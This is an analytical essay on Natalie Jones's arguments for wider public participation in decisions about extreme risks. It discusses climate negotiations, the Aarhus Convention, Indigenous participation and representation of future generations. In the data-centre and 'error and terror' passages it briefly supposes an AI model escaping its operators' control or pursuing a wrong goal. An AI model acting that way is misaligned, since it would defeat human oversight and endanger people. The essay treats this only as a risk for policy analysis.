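# Natalie Jones on public participation in decisions about extreme risks

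## Natalie Jones's case for wider participation, and the example of climate change

Natalie Jones is an international lawyer and climate policy adviser who studies who takes part in decisions about dangers to humanity as a whole, who is absent, and what is lost as a result. Jones's case for wider participation is spread across an interview with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the chapter *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (2023), and work on Indigenous peoples and on future generations.

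Jones earned degrees in physics and law in New Zealand and attended the UN climate talks as a youth observer from 2013 to 2015, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's profile, *Natalie Jones (Dr.)*. Jones then completed a Cambridge doctorate on who is entitled to a voice in global decisions, and took a research post at CSER. Jones is now a policy advisor at the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), working on a managed phase-out of oil and gas production, and remains a CSER affiliate, according to IISD's page, *Natalie Jones*.

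A global catastrophic risk is a risk of loss on a worldwide scale, and researchers often set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. "Extreme risk" covers both. Participation means taking part in a decision, and it ranges from answering a consultation to sharing control or holding it. Procedural rights concern how a body reaches its decision. They are chiefly rights to information, participation and legal review, and the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 UN treaty, grants them in environmental matters.

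Procedural justice is fairness in how a body decides and who takes part. Distributive justice is fairness in who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens. If a government floods a valley to make a reservoir, whether the villagers had a hearing is a matter of procedural justice, and what they get for their houses is a matter of distributive justice. A decision can achieve either kind without the other. For example, the government might compensate the villagers well without consulting them.

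### Why ask who is included?

Jones dates the interest to COP19 in 2013, that year's Conference of the Parties, the yearly meeting of the states that have joined the UN climate convention. In the interview with CSER, Jones recalls seeing who was in the discussions and who was not, how the exclusion worked, and how it affected the text. Everyone at such meetings knows the complaint that the people hit first and worst by climate change did least to cause it. Jones says that unfairness in the procedure itself gets less discussion but "is very real". Jones names no particular episode, so the recollection explains why Jones took up the research better than it supports the conclusion.

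Applied to existential risks, the research examines who takes part in policymaking, who should but does not, and why. Jones says these questions matter so that decision-makers take all relevant information into account, the resulting policies have credibility and legitimacy, and burdens fall fairly. The interview does not explain how participation would achieve each of these aims, but the mechanisms are not hard to infer.

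One argument for wider participation is that it gives decision-makers better information. People who live with a hazard, or with a policy against it, know things that a distant assessor does not. Jones lived through a large earthquake as a student and was struck by how policy responses can magnify a "natural" disaster, which is the kind of thing residents notice early. A body that hears from them should therefore make fewer mistakes. The argument would fail if wider bodies turned up no facts that the specialists lacked, or if the extra testimony misled as often as it informed. A simpler alternative is a good survey, which can collect what residents know without giving them a say in the decision. The argument therefore supports consultation much more than shared control.

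Credibility and legitimacy matter because many policies against extreme risks need cooperation that nobody can compel. On this view, states and citizens who took part in a decision are more likely to think it was properly made and to carry it out when it requires sacrifices. This prediction would be undermined if the losers in an open process complied no better than people who had no part in it, or if the public trusted a closed committee of experts just as much. In another sense of "legitimacy", a decision is legitimate only if the people it exposes to danger had a say, whatever they do afterwards. Data on compliance could not refute that claim, so anyone who holds it has to defend it on moral grounds and say how much safety it would be worth giving up. Jones does not say which sense she means.

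The point about burdens assumes that people who divide them up tend, out of self-interest, to leave them with whoever is absent. Counter-evidence would be cases in which newcomers took part and the burdens fell where they would have fallen anyway, or in which the newcomers were themselves well-off. The second possibility is a real concern, because opening a process can amplify those who already had a voice. Petri and Karlas (2025), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny*, describe an overrepresentation of observers from the Global North, roughly the richer countries, at the climate conferences, and concern over the fossil fuel industry's influence there.

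### From error and terror to global justice

The 2023 chapter approaches extreme risks differently. Jones starts with the field's habit of looking for the individual or small group that might cause a catastrophe, through either "error" or "terror". "Error" is an accident, such as an altered virus escaping from a laboratory, or a superintelligent machine whose makers gave it the wrong goal. "Terror" is a deliberate act, and the usual examples are sects such as Aum Shinrikyo. Jones finds both categories in books by the astronomer Martin Rees, a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Jones accepts that both dangers are real, but objects to considering only these two.

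Jones reviews other researchers who had already gone further. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) divide a risk into the hazard, a society's vulnerability to it, and the society's exposure, meaning the extent of its contact with the hazard. Vulnerability and exposure are facts about systems. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) add "commons" risks to accidents and malice. In these, many people knowingly do something harmful, such as burning fossil fuels. Individuals, too, act within systems that shape their incentives. Remedies aimed at individuals can also transform a whole society. Jones's example is Rees's discussion of a police state as the possible "least-bad safeguard" against the misuse of dangerous technology.

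Jones argues that even this newer work leaves out who causes a risk and who suffers from it, and uses climate change as the example. Between 1751 and 2017, the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions, and the European Union with the United Kingdom produced another 22%. China produced 12.7%, and India, Africa and South America produced around 3% each. Jones also cites Oxfam's figures on emissions by income. The richest 10% of the world's people caused 52% of cumulative emissions from 1990 to 2015, and the poorest 50% caused 7%, a difference of roughly 37 times per person. The division by income does not match the division by country, because the richest tenth includes people on every continent, and citizens of China and India account for about a fifth of its emissions. The countries most exposed and vulnerable to climate change are poorer ones that emitted least.

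Policies to limit climate change can also harm disadvantaged people. Hydroelectric reservoirs have displaced communities that were already marginalized, and using food crops for ethanol has raised food prices for the poor.

Jones concludes that leaving out justice distorts the understanding of the risk. Ord, for instance, describes climate change as the sum of small effects "from the choices of everyone in the world", which makes it look like a simple failure of coordination among equals. An analyst who sees it this way will miss the obstacles Jones lists: rules that let foreign investors challenge environmental regulation, debts that leave poor countries little to spend on climate measures, and patents that keep clean technology expensive.

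"Distort" is a strong word for some of this. A commons problem with very unequal contributors is still a commons problem, and the richest tenth of humanity is some 700 million people, none of whom controls the outcome. An economist could account for the inequality without abandoning the model. The charge is more convincing about politics, because anyone who ignores who caused the harm will be bad at predicting which countries will accept a treaty. It is unclear how far the charge applies to other dangers. In climate change, the people who cause the harm are unusually distinct from those who suffer it, while nobody causes an asteroid strike. Jones calls climate change only one case study and asks for research on the other dangers.

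Nearly all of this concerns distributive justice. Jones asks who benefits from a policy and who loses, but the chapter says little about who should decide. Fair distribution does not by itself require participation, since a well-meaning planner might in principle share out the burdens of climate policy fairly without asking anyone. The case for participation also needs the reasons Jones gives in the interview, including her remark that how a decision is made significantly affects the result. If people who are absent from decisions reliably end up with the burdens, then unfair burdens result partly from unfair procedure, and changing the procedure is one way to correct them.

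CSER makes this link more openly in its account of its global justice research, a programme Jones helped set up. It treats procedural injustice as a driver of risk in its own right, arguing that elites design strategies that protect their own interests, and it asks who should participate in discussions about governing global catastrophic risks. These are statements of a research agenda, and most of the findings that would support them are still to come.

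### Did the neglect of equity cause the deadlock?

Jones presents the history of the climate treaties as a series of attempts to divide burdens between countries. In the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, governments agreed on "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which meant that developed countries should take the lead. The industrialised countries, listed in an annex, took on heavier obligations. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 kept the list and set binding emissions targets only for the countries on it. As the economies and emissions of China, Brazil and South Africa grew, northern governments came to see the list as outdated. The Paris Agreement of 2015 ended the strict division, and every country now submits its own climate pledge. The agreement still treats developed and developing countries differently on matters such as finance, and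 many poorer countries make part of their pledge conditional on support.

Jones draws a warning from this. Many governments, perhaps most prominently that of the United States, dismissed the need for a justice component from the beginning. They wanted every country to cut emissions but offered poorer countries no money or technology to do so. Poorer countries refused, and Jones says this dispute laid the foundations for thirty years of disagreement.

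The warning is hard to reconcile with the history. Jones also writes that equity has taken "centre-stage" in the negotiations for nearly three decades, and governments can hardly have dismissed a principle that they wrote into the founding convention and then used to set Kyoto's targets. Jones probably means that rich countries conceded equity on paper but withheld it in practice, above all in finance. That would make the two statements consistent, but it is a narrower claim. Kyoto complicates even this claim, because the trouble there came partly from an equity rule that was in force and that northern governments no longer thought fair.

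Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, offers a rival explanation, attributing the slowness to the lack of an agreed voting rule. The convention's first conference, in Berlin in 1995, had to adopt rules of procedure, and the draft included an ordinary provision for a two-thirds vote as a last resort when consensus failed. Oil exporters, mainly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, objected. Lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests advised them and openly passed notes to their delegations during meetings. Governments never settled the matter, so they still take nearly all decisions by consensus, and a handful of objections has been enough to block, weaken or postpone many proposals.

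A government that wants to keep selling oil has its own reasons to object, and treating poor countries more fairly would not obviously remove those reasons. But the dispute over equity also helped hold up the rule. Donor countries, especially the United States and France, insisted on consensus for financial decisions, while developing countries wanted a vote.

Both explanations gained some support in November 2026, when COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended without its main political agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected a proposed pact that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, while many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, lists equity and historical responsibility among the widening disagreements. Chris Bowen, the Australian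 minister who chaired the negotiations, also blamed the geopolitical situation, as Al-Monitor's *Climate talks collapse in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) reports. This evidence indicates that the neglect of equity is one cause of the deadlock, but nobody has shown that it is the main one.

### A seat and influence

The climate talks raise a more awkward question about whether wider participation helps. The convention has 198 parties, 197 states and the EU. Berwyn (2026), in *UN's COP31 Climate Conference Fizzles Out as Global Policy Divides Deepen*, puts attendance in Antalya at more than 100,000 people. The United States has lately disengaged from international cooperation on climate, as Farand (2026) notes in *Climate's coalition of the willing*, but nearly every state has had a place in these talks for three decades. If including more people led to better decisions about global dangers,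 the benefit should be visible here, yet Petri and Karlas judge the international community far from achieving its targets.

Part of the answer is that a body can hear a broad membership without requiring consensus. Depledge points out that most other environmental conventions can fall back on a majority vote. The climate talks have also produced results under consensus, adopting both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. But majority voting has a drawback that should concern an advocate of participation. It would take away a small country's power to object, which guarantees that the others cannot ignore it. Petri and Karlas report that the talks owe much of their legitimacy to this power.

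The better reply is that a country can have a seat at the talks without having much influence. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023 the parties sent 20,204 delegates, about a hundred each on average. The convention's trust fund for poorer countries pays for two delegates per eligible party, or up to three for the least developed countries and small island states. The agenda has grown so crowded that small delegations cannot attend every meeting, and they also face visa problems, language barriers and a shortage of legal and scientific advisers. Bargaining power is just as uneven, because China and the United States produce over 40% of the world's emissions and other countries need their agreement more than they need Tuvalu's.

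Even the veto, which looks equal, favours some states over others because it can only block. It is valuable to a country content with things as they are, but nearly useless to an island that wants everyone else to change. A veto is also uncertain because the chair has some discretion over whether to heed an objection. Depledge recounts that in 2010 the president of the Cancún conference overruled Bolivia's objection, and that in 2015 the president in Paris declared the agreement adopted without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak. Chairs have passed over powerful states too, as the chair in Doha did with Russia in 2012. In 2018, however, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States blocked a text that welcomed a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming.

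Delegations have complained of something similar. At a meeting of heads of delegation in March 2026, some stressed the need for transparency, inclusiveness and full participation, according to a summary from the UNFCCC (2026), the convention's secretariat. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that several groups of developing countries were not consulted from 19 November until the final weekend of COP31. Their publisher, the Third World Network, is an advocacy organisation, and much of the account rests on unnamed sources, but it describes the kind of exclusion that Jones remembers from 2013, when countries had a formal place in the talks but no part in the conversation that mattered.

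This reply could be given whenever an inclusive process fails. If every failure proves that the inclusion was not real, no failure can count against participation. To avoid this problem, researchers could measure influence separately from results, for example by tracking whose proposals survive from one draft to the next or whom the chair consults before releasing a text. They could then see whether talks do better when influence is spread more evenly. Jones's remark that exclusion affected the text at COP19 could be checked in this way, though Jones does not give the details.

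Giving more influence to those who have been excluded would not necessarily speed up action on emissions. During COP30 in 2025, Jones complained in a social media post that a "small minority" opposed to the transition away from fossil fuels had imposed its wishes on the text. A year later, Chatterjee and Kung counted more than 100 developing countries that did not support putting a roadmap for that transition into the Antalya decision. The roadmap's supporters included Fiji and Panama as well as the EU. Both camps could claim to speak for countries that the powerful had long ignored, and giving all of those countries a stronger voice would not have settled which text the chair should adopt.

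Meanwhile, 57 countries have gone ahead in a smaller coalition to plan the phase-out of fossil fuels, Beltran (2026) reports in *Yes, There Is Some Global Action on Phasing Out Fossil Fuels*. Because such a group chooses its own members, it does not need the consent of unwilling countries, but it also cannot bind them.

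## The Aarhus Convention and what its rights would mean for extreme risks

Unlike the climate talks, which are negotiations between governments, the Aarhus Convention gives rights to individuals and associations, mostly against the authorities of their own countries. Governments adopted it in the Danish city of Aarhus in June 1998, it came into force in 2001, and it had 47 parties in February 2024, according to Environmental Standards Scotland (2024). Its stated aim is to help protect the right of everyone, in present and future generations, to live in an environment adequate to their health and well-being, and it pursues this aim through procedural rights. Few bodies of law come as close to turning Jones's argument for public participation into legal duties for officials.

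Jones does not seem to have connected the Aarhus Convention to extreme risks. The index of Jones's *Self-Determination as Voice*, a 2024 book on Indigenous peoples in international organisations, has no entry for the convention, though it has entries for dozens of other treaties and bodies. Jones is probably familiar with the convention, having taught international and EU environmental law at Cambridge, according to the Cambridge college Hughes Hall. What the convention would mean for extreme risks therefore has to be inferred from its text, and those inferences cannot be attributed to Jones.

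### Information, participation and courts

Under Article 4, anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The authority must answer within a month, or within two if the request is large or complex. Article 5 requires authorities to collect and publish information without waiting for a request. When human activity or natural causes pose an imminent threat to human health or the environment, Article 5 also requires authorities to immediately tell the people at risk whatever they know that could help those people prevent or limit the harm. On a plain reading, this covers an approaching asteroid or a new epidemic, but not a danger that is still decades away.

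Article 6 governs decisions on whether to permit a particular activity, such as a nuclear reactor, a refinery or a chemical plant. The authority first tells "the public concerned" about the application, the decisions it might take and how to take part. This means anyone the decision is likely to affect or who has an interest in it. Environmental organisations that meet the requirements of national law qualify automatically. Participation must start early, "when all options are open", and people must have enough time to prepare.

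The authority must then let them see the file free of charge. The file must describe the site, the expected emissions, the significant environmental effects and the measures to reduce them. It must also outline the main alternatives the applicant studied and include a non-technical summary. People may submit any comments or analyses they consider relevant, in writing or, where appropriate, at a hearing. The authority must take "due account" of the outcome and publish its decision with the reasons.

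An authority can receive many objections and still grant the permit, as long as it takes due account of them. It must consult the public and give reasons for its decision, which is about as much as the argument from better information can justify.

The duties become weaker as the decisions become more general. Under Article 7, authorities preparing plans and programmes relating to the environment must still involve the public early and take due account of the outcome, but the detailed rules on the file and the published reasons do not apply. For policies, authorities need only "endeavour" to provide opportunities to participate, and only "to the extent appropriate". Under Article 8, they must "strive to promote" participation when they draft regulations. The public therefore has a firmer right to be heard about one power station than about the energy policy that determines how many a country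 builds. This is a problem for extreme risks, because the most important decisions are often about general policy.

Article 9 lets someone whose request for information has failed seek review by a court or another independent body. It also lets the public concerned challenge the legality of a permit, and lets members of the public who meet the criteria in national law challenge other breaches of environmental law. These procedures must be fair, timely and "not prohibitively expensive", and the remedies include injunctions where appropriate.

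### Complaints and the British record

Members of the public can also complain to the convention's compliance committee, whose experts serve as individuals and do not represent governments. According to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2005), under which governments negotiated the treaty, the committee decides whether a complaint is admissible, forwards it to the government concerned, discusses it with both sides and drafts findings and recommendations. It is not a court and cannot annul a permit. Its findings go to the Meeting of the Parties, where the member governments decide whether to endorse them.

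A complaint about the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in England is especially relevant to extreme risks because it concerned a very unlikely but potentially very severe accident. In 2013 Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a German member of parliament, complained that the United Kingdom had given Germans no opportunity to take part in the environmental assessment. In findings adopted on 19 June 2017 (Oireachtas 2017), the committee agreed that the United Kingdom had not given the public concerned in Germany a reasonable chance to learn about the project, according to the Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention over Hinkley Point*. The committee of a separate treaty on cross-border assessments also criticised the government for failing to notify countries that fallout from an accident might reach, however unlikely the accident, Energy Voice reports.

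The public concerned can therefore include foreigners hundreds of miles away, even when the chance of harm is small, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply the convention to extreme risks. But construction had begun the year before the committee reported, and the findings were very unlikely to affect the project. A late reprimand may still improve how a government handles its next reactor. It would be no use after an existential catastrophe, so for dangers of that kind the right to seek an injunction matters more than the right to complain.

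That right is of little use to people who cannot afford to exercise it. In draft findings on another British case, the committee concluded that a court's costs order had made the procedure prohibitively expensive. It added that the costs rules in effect since April 2013 would not in principle prevent this from happening again, according to Landmark Chambers, a set of barristers in London.

The dispute was still going on in November 2025, when more than 40 environmental organisations wrote to the Prime Minister. Wildlife and Countryside Link's *The future of environmental justice?* (2025) says the United Kingdom had breached its duties on access to justice for 15 years. The signatories were responding to reports that ministers might remove the caps on costs in environmental cases, restrict judicial review further or leave the convention. The government had told Parliament it had "no plans"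 to withdraw. Some of the signatories bring environmental cases themselves, so they have a stake in the outcome, but the committee's findings support them on costs.

People who use these rights are under pressure elsewhere too. The European Environmental Bureau's *In a Time of Democratic Drift, the Aarhus Convention Holds the Line* (2025) says environmental defenders face repression "in myriad ways", and counts the creation of a special rapporteur to protect them among the convention's great achievements.

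### A permit for a data centre

Suppose a company in a member country applies to build a data centre that will draw 100 megawatts of electricity and train AI models. The convention's list of activities does not mention data centres, but Article 6 might still apply. The list includes combustion plants with a heat input of at least 50 megawatts, and large data centres usually have backup diesel generators. Generators that convert 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity would need a heat input of 250 megawatts to carry the full load. That is five times the threshold, provided the authority counts the generators as one installation. The list also includes any activity for which national law already provides public participation in an environmental impact assessment.

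Article 6(1)(b) extends the same rights, in accordance with national law, to unlisted activities that may have a significant effect on the environment. Landmark Chambers' *Public participation and emerging technologies* raises the possibility that government decisions to expand AI could come under this provision because of the resulting carbon emissions. The convention's task force on participation had emerging technologies on its agenda in 2025, but reported only that it had found "not much experience" of public participation in decisions about them.

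If Article 6 applies, residents and environmental groups could examine and contest the centre's water and electricity use, generator exhaust, noise and location. They would probably not succeed in challenging the dangers of the model.

The main obstacle is the convention's definition of environmental information. It covers human health and safety only insofar as the state of the environment affects them, or an activity affects them through the environment. A reactor accident meets this test because radiation travels through air, water and soil. An AI model that helped criminals shut down a hospital's computers, or that escaped its operators' control, might not meet it, however many people were harmed, because the harm could reach them by other routes.

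A model that helped someone design a virus is a harder case, because the virus would spread through the environment. An objector could argue that the epidemic would be an indirect effect of the data centre. In *Finch*, a 2024 case about an oil well in Surrey, the UK Supreme Court held that the council should have assessed the emissions from burning the oil, since someone was almost certain to burn it. But the court contrasted oil with materials such as steel, whose later uses can be too uncertain to assess. A data centre is more like a steelworks than an oil well, because when the authority decides on the permit, nobody has yet trained the model, and the same machines could be used to forecast the weather instead.

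Objectors could still raise the dangers of AI, because they may submit any comment they consider relevant, but the authority could fairly reply that the matter was outside its remit. Even if the authority refused the permit, the company could train the model in another country. The objectors also could not use Article 4 to demand the company's safety tests, because it covers only information that public authorities hold, and a private AI company is not normally a public authority.

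### Better decisions or a right to take part

A government that wanted the public to take part in decisions about the model itself would have to devise a new procedure, and its design would depend on the purpose of participation. Sharman, in *Objectives of Public Participation in International Environmental Decision-Making* (2023), distinguishes "substantive" participation, which improves decisions, from "normative" participation, which people are owed as a democratic right. She takes the distinction from the researcher Andy Stirling, who also includes an "instrumental" aim, to win trust and make decisions easier to carry out.

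If the aim is to improve decisions, the organisers can choose participants for what they know and consult them only at the stages where that knowledge is useful. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a powerful model might invite virologists, hospital managers and people who run electricity grids. It could hold the meetings in private and would judge them by whether the participants found dangers the developer had missed.

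If people have a right to take part, everyone the model might harm has a claim to it, including people abroad who know nothing about AI. The regulator would have to explain the risks publicly in terms a layperson could follow, hear people before it decided, and pay the expenses of those who could not otherwise attend. Since it could not hear everyone, it might choose participants by lot. By this standard, the procedure could succeed even if nobody discovered a new danger.

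A regulator could combine the approaches, for instance by giving a randomly chosen panel access to specialists, but it would have to compromise, because every place given to a virologist is one fewer for an ordinary citizen. The instrumental aim would change the list of participants again, since the regulator would favour whoever could block the decision, which in this case might well be the AI companies.

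Sharman finds both main aims in the convention. Its preamble refers to better decisions and to strengthening democracy, and the treaty as a whole presents participation as a human right. People have successfully invoked the convention in disputes over renewable energy projects they wanted to stop, which suggests that the right does not depend on good environmental results. Anyone who wants similar rights for extreme risks has to expect similar disputes. Residents might use them to delay a laboratory that develops pandemic vaccines, and on the rights-based view they would be entitled to try.

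### Secrecy and borders

The convention makes large exceptions for secrecy. A government may decide, case by case, not to apply Article 6 to activities that serve national defence if it thinks participation would harm them. Authorities may also refuse to release information if disclosure would harm international relations, defence, public security or legitimate commercial interests. They must interpret these grounds narrowly and weigh the public interest in disclosure. They may not use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. Even so, the exceptions could remove nuclear weapons, military biology and military AI from public participation almost entirely, and these are among the more likely sources of extreme risk.

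The convention is also limited by its membership, since nearly all of its parties are in Europe and Central Asia, though countries anywhere can join. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, so the convention gives no rights against the governments of the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals or the two countries that lead in AI. Latin America and the Caribbean have a similar treaty, the Escazú Agreement of 2018, which 12 countries had ratified when Sharman wrote.

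The convention largely does not cover international bodies either. Article 3(7) obliges the parties to promote its principles in international decisions about the environment, but a government can fulfil this duty without persuading anyone. The legal scholar Eric Dannenmaier, whom Sharman quotes, calls it a "duty of evangelism". In 2005 the parties adopted the Almaty Guidelines to explain how to carry it out. The guidelines recommend that participation be as broad as possible and that the people most directly affected receive help if they lack the means to attend. They also allow organisers to limit the number of participants for practical reasons, and they contain little guidance on how governments should promote any of this.

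Sharman points out that the guidelines justify participation mainly on the grounds that it improves decisions. They do not call participation in international bodies a human right, and they never mention democracy. She suggests that the parties may have expected more authoritarian states to reject such language. If so, they gave up the stronger claim to make agreement more likely. People invited only for their useful knowledge have less reason to complain if the organisers exclude them because they think they have enough knowledge already. If those people had a right to be heard, they could object that excluding them was wrong.

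Some parties to the convention have consulted groups at home before international talks, and some have argued for better access to the talks. They could do the same for meetings about AI or pandemics, but Article 3(7) would require it only if the decision concerned the environment.

### The amendment on genetically modified organisms

The parties have already extended the convention's rights to one contested technology. The original text required them to apply Article 6 to the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms only "to the extent feasible and appropriate". In 2005 they adopted an amendment at Almaty that sets "more extensive requirements" (UNECE 2009). Each party that ratifies it must inform the public and let people comment before deciding whether to permit the release or sale of a modified organism.

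The most useful part of the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* for extreme risks is its list of information that authorities may never treat as confidential. The list covers a general description of the organism, the applicant's name and address, the intended uses, the plans for monitoring and emergency response, and the environmental risk assessment. An equivalent rule for AI would require authorities to disclose who wanted to release a model and for what purpose, how the developer would detect harm, what it would do in an emergency, and how it had assessed the risks, even if the developer called this information a trade secret.

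Other parts of the amendment would be less suitable. Article 6 requires authorities to take due account of the public's views, but the amendment requires them only to "endeavour" to do so. National law may also exempt a product intended for research. The amendment applies to deliberate releases, so it would not cover laboratory work that led to the accidental escape of an altered virus. A similar AI rule would take effect when a company offered a model to the public, which would be too late if the danger arose during training or internal use. A better rule would require participation earlier, for instance before a company began an unusually large training run.

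To cover AI models, supporters of such a rule would also have to extend the convention beyond the environment or negotiate a separate treaty. The parties did not face this difficulty when they strengthened rights over modified organisms, because the convention's definition of environmental information already named these organisms as part of biological diversity.

Either course could be slow. The amendment came into force on 20 April 2025, nearly twenty years after its adoption, according to the United Nations record (2025). Three quarters of the parties had to ratify it first, and Ukraine's ratification in January 2025 met that threshold. The amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Croatia did so in June 2026, and the amendment took effect there on 8 September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. AI developers release new models every few months, so a treaty that took as long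 would regulate a technology very different from the one its negotiators had in mind. A single country could move faster, because Article 3(5) lets each party give its public broader rights than the convention requires.

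## A voice for Indigenous peoples and for future generations

The Aarhus Convention gives its rights to individuals and associations, which suits two groups badly. Many Indigenous peoples want a place in international decisions as peoples with governments of their own. The convention's stated aim also mentions future generations, but unborn people cannot speak, so living people have to speak for them. Jones has written about both groups. *Self-Determination as Voice* is about Indigenous peoples and international organisations in general, and readers have to work out what it implies for extreme risks. A 2018 paper by Jones and two co-authors deals directly with future generations and extreme risks.

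### The case for an Indigenous voice

In the 1920s Deskaheh, a leader of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, travelled from Canada to Geneva. He asked the League of Nations to admit the confederacy as a member and to hear its complaint that Canada had violated its treaties. Jones recounts that several member states supported him, but that Canada and Britain objected and the League never heard him in person. The League turned away two Māori leaders the following year.

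Self-determination is the principle that peoples should control their own destinies. In *Participation in International Governance and the Logic of Self-Determination*, the book's first chapter, Jones argues that the law on self-determination has developed by providing remedies for domination. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that colonised peoples were entitled to independence. This did not help Indigenous peoples in countries that were already independent, and those in newly independent colonies only came under new rulers. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, recognised that Indigenous peoples also have a right to self-determination. Jones reasons that the law can therefore respond to new forms of domination as well.

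Jones argues that international organisations, and groups of states acting together, dominate Indigenous peoples. The definition comes from the philosophers Philip Pettit and Iris Marion Young: one agent dominates another if it can interfere without considering the other's interests or opinions, even if it never does. Sometimes they do interfere, as when the European Community banned imports of seal-pup skins. Its lawmakers did not expect to harm Indigenous peoples, and the ban's preamble called their hunting legitimate. But the European market for seal fur collapsed, and Inuit hunters, many of them in Canada, lost cash income they depended on. An exemption for Inuit hunting came too late to restore the market. Well-meant policies against extreme risks could do similar harm. Protected areas set up under the Convention on Biological Diversity, for example, have sometimes excluded Indigenous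 peoples from their own land.

Jones does not think it enough for a national government to speak for an Indigenous people, because the two often want different things. The Sámi, for example, live in four countries, none of which can speak for all of them. Jones also thinks it is not enough to take part as a non-governmental organisation (NGO). To gain consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council, an NGO needs a headquarters, an executive officer and a certificate of registration, which many Indigenous organisations lack. Some of these organisations also govern territory and so object to the word "non-governmental".

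Critics reply that a people who can already vote in their own country would get a second chance to influence the same decision if they were also represented internationally. Jones answers that a people differs from a trade union or a political party because it has a right to self-determination. This argument will persuade only readers who already accept that the right applies beyond a country's borders.

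### Does international law require it?

A good argument for a right to participate does not show that the right exists in law. Article 41 of the Declaration comes closest to stating such a right, because it says that "ways and means of ensuring participation" shall be established for Indigenous peoples on issues affecting them. But the Declaration is not a treaty and is not legally binding by itself.

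Jones therefore turns to customary international law, whose rules arise from the conduct of states and not from a treaty. A customary rule needs a widespread and consistent practice that states follow because they accept it as law (*opinio juris*). A government that invites Indigenous delegates only because they are useful adds to the practice but not to its acceptance as law.

Indigenous peoples have taken part in many international bodies since 1982, when the UN created its Working Group on Indigenous Populations. The UN added a Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues in 2000, and UNESCO, the World Bank and regional bodies have also included Indigenous participants. Jones concludes that it is "arguable" that a customary rule "exists, or is at least emerging", as quoted in Nicholson's (2024) review of the book, *An Indigenous Right to Be Heard on the International Stage?*

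The Local Communities and Indigenous Peoples Platform, set up under the climate convention, shows how hard it is to prove that states accept a legal duty. Some states and the climate conference have said that the Declaration requires Indigenous participation in the Platform. Jones treats this as a sign that states are beginning to accept such participation as a legal duty. Nicholson objects that these statements may only describe what Article 41 says, since a government can agree that a document calls for something without agreeing that the document binds it. Jones concedes this for Australia, which supported Indigenous participation in the Platform but does not regard the Declaration as binding. Nicholson thinks the objection applies to any state that cites only the Declaration.

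Even if states accepted a duty, they could still disagree about how much participation it required. Jones describes a range from consultation, an advisory body or a single committee seat, through sharing power with states, to exclusive control. An advisory Platform would satisfy a duty to consult while leaving every decision to the climate conference. Jones finds that Indigenous peoples tend to have the least say in the most powerful of the bodies covered in the book, and that states usually keep the final decision.

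Nicholson also thinks Jones gives too little weight to economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which have mostly excluded Indigenous peoples. If states include them in environmental talks but not trade talks, the practice may not be general enough to create a rule.

Jones's cautious wording answers the first objection fairly well, because a rule can be emerging before most states have accepted it. Nicholson accordingly calls his own criticisms "just quibbles". But Jones is less cautious in the summary of her *Conclusion* (2024), which refers to "the conclusion that the right is part of customary international law", without the word "arguable". Cautious wording also helps less with the economic bodies. Jones could defend a narrower rule covering the environment, development and human rights, but it would not apply to trade and investment treaties, which she considers the only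 treaties that have consistently achieved their aims.

Jones also worries that Indigenous participation may create an "illusion of inclusion". By inviting Indigenous delegates, an organisation can make itself look legitimate while the economic arrangements that take their land and wealth continue. Jones does not think this disproves the right or makes participation pointless. But it means counting seats is a poor test of whether Indigenous peoples have any power. A government planning a dangerous experiment could hold hearings for Indigenous peoples, change nothing and cite the hearings as evidence of fairness.

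### Six institutions for future generations

People who do not exist yet cannot vote or ask to take part in decisions. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018) argue in *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* that governments therefore have too little reason to prevent extreme risks. A country that reduces such a risk bears much of the cost, while the benefits go to the whole world and largely to people not yet born. The paper assumes that those people's interests matter and compares six institutions meant to defend them.

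| Country | Institution | Years | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Committee for the Future, in parliament | From 1993 | Research and advice |
| Israel | Commission for Future Generations, in parliament | 2001–2006 | Proposing bills and, in effect, vetoing them |
| Scotland | Future Forum, a company funded by parliament | From 2005 | Research and public debate |
| Hungary | Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Investigating complaints and taking legal action |
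| Singapore | Centre for Strategic Futures, in the Prime Minister's Office | From 2009 | Research and training for officials |
| Wales | Commissioner for Future Generations | From 2016 | Reviewing public bodies and making recommendations |

Jones and colleagues look for three signs of success: influence on present decisions, clearer public discussion of what the living owe to later generations, and the institution's own survival. They admit that influence is a vague measure because the institutions had different jobs. Survival is easier to measure, but it is harder to interpret because an office may last by doing good work or by inconveniencing no one, and politicians may abolish an office because it was effective.

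Hungary's commissioner was among the strongest of these institutions. Parliament elected the commissioner, who had to be a lawyer with environmental expertise and could not have belonged to a political party in the previous four years. Citizens could complain about anything that might affect their constitutional right to a healthy environment. The commissioner took up more than 200 substantive cases a year, won many of them, and could demand, with police backing, that a damaging activity stop. Within four years, under a new constitution drafted by the governing party, Fidesz, Hungary merged its four commissioners into one post, which had far weaker powers to do this work and a much smaller budget. The authors think the commissioner's interventions against private and government interests probably created pressure for the change.

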